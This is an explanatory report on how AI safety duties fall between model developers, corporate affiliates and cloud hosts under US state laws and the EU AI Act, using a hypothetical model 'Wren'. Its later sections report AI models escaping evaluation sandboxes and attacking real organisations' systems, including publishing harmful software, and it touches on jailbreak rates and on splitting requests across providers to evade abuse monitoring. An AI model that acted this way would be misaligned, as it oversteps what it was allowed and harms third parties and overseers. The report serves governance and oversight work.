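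The British regulator, Ofcom, faced a similar limit. It opened an investigation into X on 12 January, but said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, because of how the Online Safety Act treats chatbots. The same group offered the same abilities through X and the standalone service, but Ofcom could fully investigate only X.

### Revenue counts, but the duties stay with the developer

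California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to much graver harms than these. It covers catastrophic risks, such as help with a biological weapon, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow it closely.

All three define an affiliate as a person or company that controls another, is controlled by it, or is under the same control, directly or through intermediaries. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

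AGORA's archive copy of the Californian act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), mentions affiliates only in their definition and in this revenue test. Every duty falls on the frontier developer or the large frontier developer. The same is true of the main duties in New York and Illinois, as the table shows.

| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report when deploying a new or substantially modified model | Every frontier developer |
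| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Every frontier developer, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large frontier developers |
| Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results to the transparency report | Large frontier developers |
| Send the state a regular summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Large frontier developers |
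| File a statement of ownership | Large frontier developers, in New York and Illinois only |

An affiliate's revenue can therefore create duties for the developer without creating any for the affiliate. It also exposes the developer to the main fines, which the acts impose only on large frontier developers. California's fines go up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

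This is a sensible way to stop a rich company from avoiding the law by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary, but it does much less to make the group's products consistent. The statutes require a large developer to follow a framework that applies to its frontier models, but the developer writes the framework and chooses the tests. A promise to test Wren's safeguards in every channel becomes enforceable, but if the developer promises only to test Wren before the first release, it may still comply without testing the homework helper separately.

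The transparency report has a similar gap. A developer must publish a new report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, and its framework must explain how it decides which modifications are substantial. It is unclear whether a subsidiary that changes a filter has modified the model. The report must describe intended uses and general restrictions, and a large developer must summarise its results, but none of the three acts requires separate results for each channel. Illinois requires large developers' summaries to be machine-readable, which should make different developers' models easier to compare, but this will not help anyone compare Wren's channels if the developer has published only one set of results.

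### Where an affiliate might become a developer

The line between developer and affiliate is less clear than the revenue test suggests. A parent company that orders a training run and supplies the computers might have "initiated the training", which would make it a frontier developer itself, whereas a parent that only funds a laboratory has not trained anything. New York and Illinois also define a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert". Either state could use that phrase to treat a parent and laboratory that trained a model together as one developer, though a court might decide that ordinary cooperation within a corporate group is not enough.

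The total that counts towards 10²⁶ operations includes a model's original training and any fine-tuning the developer adds. However, California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". A subsidiary that added a small amount of training to its parent's model, Wren, used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations itself, so it probably falls outside the definition. Illinois leaves out those words, so the subsidiary's status there is less certain.

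All three acts define "deploy" as making the model available to a third party, without specifying whether an affiliate is a third party. If it is, the developer must publish a transparency report when it first supplies Wren to the homework company. If it is not, the duty arises later, when the public gets access through the affiliate, which has no duty to publish. A court would probably treat the developer as making Wren available through its affiliate, because otherwise any group could avoid the report by selling through a sister company. A developer can avoid this uncertainty by publishing before the first transfer.

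The acts also do not define control or set a percentage of shares that amounts to it, so a cloud company with a large minority stake in a developer might or might not be an affiliate. If it is, a large cloud company's revenue would put even a small laboratory far over the threshold.

California's act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, and all three acts exclude the federal government's lawful activity from what counts as catastrophic risk. If the ministry in the Wren example were an American federal department, its version could therefore fall partly outside these laws.

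Congress could also narrow the state laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the administration's main attempts to override them had not produced a federal statute by late November 2026. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since proposed letting states keep rules more protective than the federal ones.

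### What the states learn about the owners

New York and Illinois require a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. New York's rule is in *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the New York State Senate bill that rewrote the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that New York opened its registration portal on 10 November.

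The developer must list every name it does business under. Which owners it must disclose depends on whether it or its ultimate parent is privately held or publicly traded. A private company must list everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of the developer or did so in the past five years, while a publicly traded company must list only owners of at least 50 per cent. New York requires a new statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or any of the information changes materially. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a new one every year.

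These statements show the state who owns the developer, but they do not have to list sister companies, subsidiaries or the clouds that host the model. An official could read that a retail group owns Wren's developer without learning that another company in the group sells Wren to children. New York's regulator can consider further reporting requirements, so it could ask for a list of channels without a new statute. California does not require an ownership statement, though its Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to change the definition of a large frontier developer.

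The penalty for a missing statement, $1,000 a day, applies when "any person" develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a current filing. Taken literally, this could include a host. But only large frontier developers have to file, and neither act defines a large frontier model, so a fine on a host would be easy to contest. Both states will publish the names of developers that have filed, so a cautious host can check the list.

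National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that a company does not become subject to the developer's requirements just by buying an AI application.

California and Illinois protect staff who handle the risk of critical incidents if they report a catastrophic danger, and require large frontier developers to give these staff an anonymous way to raise concerns. Those obligations also fall on the developer, so a safety tester at the homework company may have no such channel unless the group chooses to share one.

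### The provider under European law

The EU's AI Act puts the duties on a model's provider, which is whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has it developed, and places it on the European market under its own name or trademark. A parent that commissions a model and sells it under its own brand can therefore be the provider even if a subsidiary did all the training. The definition does not depend on revenue. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, so it can cover a small laboratory that has no wealthy affiliates.

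A sister company that builds an app on Wren normally becomes the provider of an AI system, whose duties differ from those of a model provider. If it also retrains the model, it counts as the provider of a new model under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines only when the retraining uses more than a third of the original computing power. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, that threshold is 10²⁶, far more than adapting the model for a homework app would take.

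The code of practice binds the providers that sign it. In 2025 xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. A provider that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a signatory prepares a model report for the Commission's AI Office. The report describes the model and its expected uses, how the company assessed and reduced the risks, and why it considers them acceptable. It also includes reports from any outside evaluators. The signatory must describe the versions of the model on the market and how their risks and safeguards differ. If anyone offered the ministry's version of Wren in Europe, Wren's developer would have to explain why that version refuses less. It is less clear whether this requirement covers an app company's own filter, which may count as part of the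 app instead of a version of the model.

The public sees much less than the AI Office. A signatory must publish a summary of its framework and model reports only to the extent necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The American states have less power to inspect a developer's evidence but require developers to publish more of it.

Commitment 8 of the code covers how a signatory assigns responsibility for systemic risk internally. A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees the risk. Senior managers are responsible for the risks that arise from their work, and can delegate parts of this work to people below them. A different senior manager, who does not also run the core business of building and selling the model, supports and monitors them, and an assurance function such as internal audit checks the arrangement. The signatory must also give these people enough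 staff, money and computing power.

This would fill the gap that Stelling and colleagues found in most frameworks, which did not make clear who had the final say. But it covers only the signatory's own organisation. If a sister company controls the homework helper's filters, a manager at the developer may be responsible for a risk she has no authority to reduce. The parent company would have to give her that authority or appoint someone with the same role at the sister company.

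### A small laboratory with a rich parent

Suppose Wren's developer is a small laboratory with annual revenue of $40 million, which used 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train Wren. A retail group with revenue of $6 billion owns both the laboratory and the homework helper's maker, which earns $80 million. The cloud company earns $50 billion but has no stake in any of them. The laboratory runs no consumer app, and Wren is sold under the laboratory's name in all three states and in Europe.

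The laboratory and its affiliates have combined revenue of $6.12 billion, so the laboratory is a large frontier developer. The cloud company's $50 billion does not count. If the founders had kept the laboratory independent, its revenue would have been $40 million. The state laws would still have required it to produce the basic transparency report, report incidents and be truthful in its statements about catastrophic risk. In California and Illinois, it would also have had to tell its safety staff their rights and not retaliate against those who report dangers. But it would not have been subject to the duties reserved for large developers or the main fines.

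The following table shows the main duties once all the rules are in force. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that most of the Illinois act starts on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit requirements start a year later.

| Law | Laboratory | Parent | Homework company | Cloud company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Tests as its framework promises; publishes the framework and results; reports incidents within 15 days | No duties, but its revenue counts | No duties, but its revenue counts | No duties |
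| New York | The same, with incidents reported within 72 hours and an ownership statement every two years | Appears in the laboratory's statement | No duties, but its revenue counts | Probably no duties |
| Illinois | As in New York, with a yearly statement, machine-readable summaries and an outside audit | Appears in the laboratory's statement | No duties, but its revenue counts | Probably no duties |
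| EU, if the laboratory signs the code | Tests Wren for systemic risk; sends a model report to the AI Office; publishes a summary if needed | None as provider, unless it sells Wren under its own name | Separate duties for its app | None as provider of Wren |

The laboratory has nearly all the duties but controls neither the homework helper nor the cloud service, which matters most after an incident. Suppose thieves copy Wren's weights from the cloud company's servers and someone is injured as a result. The cloud company learns of this on 1 March but does not tell the laboratory until 20 March. The laboratory then has until 23 March to report to New York and Illinois, and until 4 April to report to California. If it does so, it has met every deadline, even though the states heard nothing for three weeks. None of the three acts requires the cloud company to report the incident or warn the laboratory.

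A contract can close that gap by requiring the cloud company to notify the laboratory on the same day. New York and Illinois would then hear by 4 March. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* advises companies to review their contracts with AI developers for safety and reporting duties. The laboratory should do the same with its contracts, because it needs information that only its partner has. It should also secure the right to test the cloud company's configuration and to hear about changes before they go live.

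The homework company is an easier case because the parent can order it to cooperate. However, no statute in the table requires the parent to do so, and the American laws give the laboratory a reason not to push for it. If the laboratory's framework promises a test of every affiliate's product and the homework company skips one, the laboratory could be fined up to $1 million in California alone. It can avoid that risk by promising less. A parent that wants the same standard throughout the group may have to adopt one itself and accept responsibility when a subsidiary falls short.

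## Who tests and who approves when a partner releases the model

No parent company can order Wren's cloud host to cooperate with the developer, and the three American state laws do not require the host to test anything. The two companies therefore have to agree on who tests the hosted service and who can stop its release. They could set up a joint approval board, the host could run a second evaluation, or the host could rely on the developer's evidence.

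Suppose the developer attacks the safeguards of its chat app and gets useful help with 2 per cent of harmful requests. The host runs Wren at lower precision behind different filters, and its service would give useful help with 5 per cent. Under a joint board, both companies test before the launch, the board sees both figures, and the companies delay the launch until they agree what to do. If the host runs a second evaluation, it finds the 5 per cent and can hold back its own service while the chat app launches on time. If the host relies on the developer, nobody measures the 5 per cent, and the host's customers see only the developer's figure of 2 per cent.

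| | Joint approval board | Second evaluation by the host | Reliance on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What passes between the companies | Both companies' results and release plans | The model, the developer's report and, if the host shares them, its own findings | The model and the developer's report |
| Who can stop the hosted release | Either company, if the board needs both to agree | The host, or the developer by withholding the model | The same, but the host has little evidence for stopping it |
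| What happens when they disagree | The release waits, or senior executives settle the matter | The host delays, adds safeguards, publishes its own finding or declines to sell | Usually nothing, because the host has no result to set against the developer's |

Real contracts vary, and companies can combine these arrangements.

### A board staffed by both companies

The main example of a joint board is Microsoft and OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, supplied the computers that trained its models, sold access to those models through its Azure cloud and built them into its own products. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) reports that the two companies established the board's processes in 2021, well before any regulation called for them.

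According to Microsoft, the companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or before "downstream deployment", which would include a partner's product. Staff used Microsoft's internal standard for responsible AI and OpenAI's experience of building and releasing models to prepare documents for the board. These covered how the companies had identified, measured and managed the risks, with adversarial testing and outside evaluations "as appropriate". The review also looked for capabilities the model might have. Microsoft says it then ran a separate review of the product with its filters and instructions in place.

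This order is sensible because both companies consider the weights once, and the company that builds the product tests what it has added. Microsoft says that its experts attacked the Bing chatbot application in numerous rounds before the limited preview, while other testers looked for problems that ordinary use might cause. It also says that it updated its measurements each time the product changed, which is the right response to configuration drift if the new tests finish before the change reaches users.

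Microsoft's account of the review does not give the thresholds or explain how the board voted and whose view prevailed if the companies disagreed. Somebody also has to judge that a model has reached a threshold before the board sees it. If the host's engineers allow Wren fewer tries per task than the developer does, they may conclude that it falls short of the threshold and go ahead without a review. A safer rule would send every new checkpoint to the board unless both companies agree that it falls below the threshold. That would mean more paperwork, but neither company could exempt a model alone.

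### The test in India

Microsoft released a preview of its new Bing chatbot in February 2023. According to Fortune (2023), the chatbot told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported that Microsoft had been testing the chatbot publicly in November 2022, apparently with users in India, and that similar problems were already evident.

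Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. That may well be true of 2020, but it doesn't establish which model people in India were using two years later.

The question came up again in 2024, when OpenAI insiders complained publicly about the company's attitude to safety. According to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw told the New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4. The article says Microsoft has since confirmed that it did test GPT-4 on Bing in India.

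In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave a fuller account in the New Yorker. According to Madhyamam Online's summary, OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the joint board. *OpenAI #16*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes a passage in which an employee took Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, aside after a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had not mentioned it during many hours of briefing. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the matter "just was kind of completely ignored".

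| Point | Who supports it | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft tested a chatbot on the public in India before the 2023 launch | Microsoft and Windows Central | Agreed |
| The test used GPT-4 | The New Yorker, and Microsoft after an earlier denial, according to Madhyamam Online | Apparently agreed now |
| Microsoft lacked the joint board's approval | The New Yorker | Reported; the confirmation described covers only the use of GPT-4 |
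| OpenAI had advised against the test | The New Yorker, as Madhyamam Online summarises it | Reported |
| Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors | The New Yorker | Reported |

The reports are not fully consistent. The passage that thezvi quotes calls the model an early version of ChatGPT, while Madhyamam Online calls it GPT-4. Madhyamam Online also says that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time. But if OpenAI advised against the test, somebody at the company must have known about it beforehand, and Altman can be blamed for leaving it out of his briefing to the directors only if he knew about it by then.

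Microsoft said in 2023 that GPT-4 went through the joint review. That could be true even if the New Yorker is right, because the board might have reviewed the model for the February launch but not approved the test in India a few months earlier. A claim that a model passed a review is therefore incomplete without the date of the review and the channels it covered.

If the account is accurate, the board failed because Microsoft could release the model to users without the board's consent, and OpenAI could not shut down a service running on Microsoft's computers. A joint board for Wren would have more power if the host's servers could load a new checkpoint only after both companies had approved it electronically. A determined host could probably bypass this control, but it could no longer claim that one of its teams had simply missed a step.

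The agreement would also need to define a release. In February 2023 a Microsoft vice-president, Yusuf Mehdi, defended public trials of new products: "You have to get it out and test it with people." *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes the remark as an example of testing "in the wild". An engineer who considers a small public trial a test may not think it needs a release review. But for its users the trial is a release, so the agreement should count any use by someone outside the two companies as one.

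In May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, his lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Piedmont Exedra reports that an expert witness paid by Musk's side criticised this conduct on the assumption that the lawyer could prove it, so the testimony doesn't establish that it happened. Still, a review that one executive can declare unnecessary gives a partner little assurance, and a joint board should confirm any exemption in writing to both companies.

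### Whether the board still exists

The board, or something like it, probably still existed in September 2026. That month, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described a safety board with staff from both companies that helps determine when models are safe to release, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft President Backs Deployment of AI Safety Evaluators* (2026). Bloomberg does not name the board, and "helps determine" could mean anything from giving advice to holding a veto.

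OpenAI describes its approvals differently in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It says models need a safety review to advance from research to internal use and then to external release. Two OpenAI bodies may be involved: the Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This is compatible with Smith's account, since a joint review could follow an internal one, but it leaves unclear which body makes the final decision on a model that Microsoft wants to sell.

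The committee cannot fill the gap at the hosts because its remit, quoted by the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), extends no further than the affiliates OpenAI controls. It could stop OpenAI from supplying Microsoft with a new model, but it has no direct authority over a partner that already has the weights.

A board with only two companies also now covers less of the market. HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* reports that a deal announced on 27 April 2026 lets OpenAI sell its products and programming interface through any cloud. Microsoft and OpenAI can still review a new model's weights together, but Microsoft has no obvious right to inspect a rival cloud's filters.

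If Wren had five hosts and a separate joint board with each, the boards could reach five different decisions about the same checkpoint. A single board with all the hosts would be more consistent, but competing hosts would learn about one another's launch plans and weaknesses. One compromise is to set a shared minimum standard for every channel and have the developer and each host review that host's configuration privately.

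### Grok on Azure

Microsoft evaluated Grok 4 as a host selling another company's model. xAI released the model on 9 July 2025, days after its Grok chatbot posted praise of Hitler on X. Microsoft's red team, staff who attack a system to find its faults, tested Grok 4 throughout July. *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (Çıtak, 2025) relays The Verge's report that one source called some early findings "very ugly". Microsoft prepared a private preview for a few customers instead of launching it to everyone on its Azure AI Foundry service.

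This was slower than Microsoft's recent practice. Earlier in 2025 the company had rushed DeepSeek's R1 model onto Azure and had Grok 3 ready for its May developer conference, and it usually offered new OpenAI models there on the day of their release. The delay shows that a host can withhold a model from its own platform without the developer's agreement. It did not affect people who used Grok through xAI.

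When Microsoft opened Grok 4 to more customers, it announced that it had worked with xAI for a month on "responsible design" and had run safety tests and compliance checks on the model. Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's filter for harmful text and images, was on by default and included in the advertised price. Microsoft did not say in the announcement whether the month's work changed the model or only the service around it. If xAI changed the weights for Azure, its own test results might come from a different checkpoint than the one Microsoft offers.

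Microsoft then reported in *Grok 4* (2025), the model's page in the Azure catalogue, that its evaluations had found the model "less aligned" than other models it had evaluated and offered through Azure Direct, the range it sells itself. Microsoft reported a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks, and warned that Grok 4 might produce explicit content more readily than other models. Microsoft's *grok-4-20-reasoning* and *grok-4.3* give similar warnings about later versions.

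| | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20 Reasoning | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, compared with other Azure Direct models | "Less aligned" | "Less safe" | "Less safe" |
| Harmful content named | Explicit content | Hateful, sexual and violent content, and content glorifying self-harm | The same |
| Jailbreaks | Lower benchmark scores | "Significantly higher" success rates | The same |
| Safety instructions and content filter | Customers should use both | Customers must use both | Customers must use both |
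| Whether these are enough | The filter may miss some kinds of harm | They "will probably not mitigate all the risks" | The same |
| Status in the catalogue | Not stated | Generally available | Preview |

Microsoft tightened the conditions of sale in response to the later findings but kept selling the models. It offered Grok 4.20 as a finished product despite the warning. It also told customers to run their own evaluations before putting any of the three models into live use. A business building on Grok might therefore have to consider xAI's tests, Microsoft's and its own.

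The change from "less aligned" to "less safe" does not show that Grok became worse. Microsoft may only have changed its wording, and both phrases compare Grok with a range of other models that can change. Suppose attackers succeed 30 per cent of the time against one version of Grok and 10 per cent against the average model, and a year later the figures are 15 and 5. The success rate against Grok would have halved, but Grok would still be less safe than the average model, so the catalogue entry could stay the same. A buyer likewise cannot tell from the nearly identical text for 4.20 and 4.3 which is safer.

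Microsoft puts safety benchmark scores in a separate tab and a chart. The written findings don't include rates of harmful answers, numbers of prompts, margins of error or the names of the models compared. Readers can't tell from them how much of the gap the filter closes, which is probably what customers most need to know. The findings would be much more useful if they included figures for each kind of harm with the filter on and off.

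Microsoft refers customers to xAI's model cards for details of how xAI evaluated and reduced the main risks. It does not compare its own findings with xAI's for each risk. That comparison would have to cover hateful, sexual and violent content, self-harm and jailbreaks, and state for each whether xAI had tested the same thing, which safeguards were on, and whether the two companies got similar results. Without it, a customer who finds a reassuring score in xAI's model card and a warning in Microsoft's catalogue may not be able to tell whether the companies disagree or tested different things.

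Basic facts about the configuration can differ between documents. Microsoft's launch announcement lists Grok 4's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) as 128,000 tokens, while the catalogue lists it as 256,000. Microsoft may have raised the limit after the announcement. A safety tester would need to know which figure was current, because a longer context window gives an attacker more room to bury a harmful request in other text or keep pressing after the model refuses.

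Microsoft earns money when customers use Grok, which makes an unfavourable finding more credible than a favourable one would have been. But it has also invested billions of dollars in xAI's rival OpenAI and sells OpenAI's models through the same cloud, so it also has a commercial interest in an unfavourable finding. An outsider with access to the prompts and transcripts could check whether the comparison was fair.

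### Relying on the developer's evidence

A host that runs no safety tests of its own passes on the developer's findings. Microsoft did this in part for OpenAI's models, even while the joint board was reviewing them. It wrote a "Transparency Note" on the capabilities and limits of the models in its Azure OpenAI service, and says the note builds on OpenAI's system cards. It is reasonable to use system cards as evidence about the weights, but they cannot establish how well Azure's own filters work.

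Who can see how customers use a model, and who checks for abuse, can depend on who runs the servers. In 2025, Amazon ran Claude on its Bedrock service in accounts that Anthropic could not enter, so Anthropic did not see customers' prompts or the model's answers. Amazon used automated checks to look for abuse. Google also offered Claude as a managed service on its Vertex AI platform. When Microsoft added Claude to Foundry in November 2025, the model ran on Anthropic's infrastructure, and Microsoft handled access and billing. These arrangements may have changed, and customers should ask about them for each new model.

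When Anthropic runs the model, its test results are more likely to apply to the cloud customer, because Anthropic controls both the weights and the serving software. When the cloud company runs the model, the customer also needs to know whether that company uses the same classifiers, updates them on the same day and responds the same way when one is triggered. A Bedrock customer who writes no system prompt should not expect Fable 5 to handle conversations about self-harm as well as it does on claude.ai. The customer can expect results like those from Anthropic's API only if the safeguards and serving software match.

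Splitting the traffic between companies also weakens monitoring. Suppose Wren's developer and host each investigate any customer who sends more than ten suspicious requests in a day. If someone sends eight to the developer's chat app and eight to the host, neither company investigates, even though the total is sixteen. Sharing every conversation would harm privacy and might breach the host's contracts. The companies could instead share a short alert about accounts that come close to the limit, though they would need a lawful way to recognise that two accounts belong to one person.

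A developer may not be able to withdraw a model by itself when another company hosts it. British MPs on the business, innovation, science and trade committee questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta about this and other risks. According to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI said the company could pause the training or deployment of a dangerous model that it controlled, but that it does not always have control when someone else makes the model available. Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic said his company would withdraw a model if British agencies presented convincing evidence that it was dangerous. TVN24 reports that both men added the caveat that outside companies may run the models on infrastructure the developer does not fully control.

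The developer has far more power over a release before it delivers the model to the host. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reports that Duff Gordon told the committee OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't refuse enough". Cloud customers cannot get a model that its developer never supplied, but once the host has a copy, the developer needs the host's help to keep it from them.

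Suppose Wren's developer discovers on a Friday evening that a simple trick defeats the biology safeguards in every channel. The developer can close its own app within an hour. But the host's contract requires only "reasonable cooperation", the host's lawyers read the request on Monday morning, and the host's service stays open for about 60 more hours. A contract that names a person on call and requires the host to disable the model within two hours would remove most of that delay. The host would reasonably want limits on such a clause, since its customers may depend on Wren and a developer could misuse it in a commercial dispute. The contract could require the host to disable the model first and let an arbitrator award compensation later if the developer had no good reason for the request.

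### When a second test is worth its cost

Repeating a test is useful if the repeat can catch something the original missed. Suppose the developer's tests and the host's tests each miss a particular fault 20 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only 4 per cent of the time. If the host reuses the developer's prompts, harness and grader, its tests may make nearly the same mistakes, and the chance that both miss the fault would then stay close to 20 per cent. Such a repeat can still reveal a fault in how the host serves the model, but it gives little evidence of whether the developer tested the right things.

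This conflicts with the need for comparable results. Two companies that use the same method can easily compare their scores, but they may miss the same faults. Using different methods can catch more faults, though the companies may then struggle to explain why their scores differ. The host could divide its effort between running the developer's test, to check that the service matches, and trying attacks it designs itself.

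Repeating every safety test at every host soon takes a lot of time. If Wren's developer released ten versions a year through five hosts, and a complete safety test took 15 working days, the hosts would spend 750 days repeating work that took the developer 150. If each host instead fully tested two versions of its own choosing and spent four days on each of the other eight, checking only what it had changed, the hosts' total would fall to 310 days. The developer would not know in advance which versions a host would test in full, so it would have a reason to be careful with all of them.

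Most hosts also lack the expertise to run some tests. When Microsoft agreed to let American and British government institutes test its models, its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said that testing for national-security risks depends on expertise that those institutes and the agencies they work with "uniquely" hold, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. Microsoft's written findings on Grok are consistent with this, since they cover offensive and harmful content and jailbreaks but not biological weapons or cyberattacks. A host's second evaluation is probably most useful for testing the filters, instructions and tools that the host controls. It would rarely be worthwhile for each cloud company to recruit virologists to repeat the developer's virus questions.

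Buyers may find two results harder to use than one. If the developer reports that Wren gives harmful help 2 per cent of the time and the host reports 5 per cent, a customer may distrust both figures or choose the one that supports a decision already made. Even so, an unexplained warning seems better than none. Microsoft's notes on Grok lack detail, but they give a business a reason to keep the filter on and test its own product, a reason it might not have had from the developer's evidence alone.

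The risk grows when several hosts sell the same model. If each publishes its own safety results without explaining its method, the host with the most lenient test will appear to offer the safest service and may win customers from hosts that tested more strictly. To discourage this, each host could publish its configuration and its rates with and without its own safeguards, next to the developer's figure and a sentence explaining why they differ. The developer should be able to see the findings and reply before publication, but not to block them.

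## When several developers use the same outside evaluator

An outside evaluator is an independent organisation that tests models for developers, usually under contract. It can run the same test on every host's service, so that no host gains an advantage from a lenient test. It can also give the developer's and the ministry's versions of Wren the same hacking tasks, harness and time limits. Rival developers have similar reasons to share an evaluator. An evaluator that has run the same exercise on four companies' models can tell each company whether its score is unusual, and no company has to build its own realistic simulated network.

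The drawback is that a fault in the evaluator's environment can affect every client's results at once without creating a gap between their scores that would prompt someone to investigate.

### An open connection in Irregular's tests

Irregular is an Israeli company that tests the hacking abilities of models from leading developers. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. Before a release, Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations on the new model and at least one older model for comparison, and delivers results within 48 to 72 hours.

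In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that a model had reached the internet from one of Irregular's environments and gained access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had instructions stating that they had no internet access. Both companies had also reduced the models' safeguards, as is usual in a capability test, so outsiders relied on the environment being sealed to protect them.

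Anthropic found the fault because of a different incident. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a separate test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents in six runs:

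- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the exercise's fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used what it learned from one of them to enter a security company's systems.
- In one run, an internal research model entered an unrelated company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

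That review missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic reported in September. It was a single run from January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The review had relied on an AI agent, which overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other cases as severe.

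Anthropic told Irregular about the first three incidents on 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI about a similar incident two days later, and says it notified all the relevant developers in late July. The public learned of the incidents over a period of seven weeks.

| Company | Date of disclosure | Incidents | Models named | Who found the fault | What the company left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Three, in six runs | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unnamed research model | Anthropic | How many runs each affected exercise had |
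| OpenAI | 4 August | One | None | Irregular, which told OpenAI | The model, the number of runs and when it happened |
| Meta | 5 August | One | None confirmed | Apparently Irregular | The model and what it did inside the other company |
| Anthropic | 9 September | One more, in one run | An early version of Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | A full analysis of the new case |
| Google | 18 September | Three, in May | None, though not its latest | Irregular, which told Google | The model |

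None of the four companies named the organisations affected. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google had not thought the incidents warranted public disclosure because they caused no harm. Google gave its account to the press, and outlets reported it differently. TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* describes three fictional companies that shared names with real ones, while Engadget describes only one.

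The details of Meta's case are also unclear. A Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites unnamed sources who identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and said it had changed the other company's internal systems. A letter to Meta published by the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) treats the model's name as part of Meta's disclosure, but the AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* records that Meta had not publicly confirmed the name.

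The table lists nine incidents in total, but that number is not very meaningful because the companies count incidents differently. Anthropic counts four runs against one company as a single incident, while Google counts each run separately. If each run were counted, Anthropic alone would have seven incidents. Irregular also says that different models attacked the same real domain, so one organisation may appear in several companies' disclosures.

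### Whether this was one issue

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, says that the customers' disclosures all refer to the same underlying issue and "are not materially separate incidents". It traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario. A spokesperson said the same about Google's case in September, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*.

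A common cause is plausible, since all four developers describe an unintended connection in Irregular's environments. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that one badly configured environment is mostly a problem of managing a supplier, whereas if four companies had independently lost control of their models, the main worry would be what the models can do.

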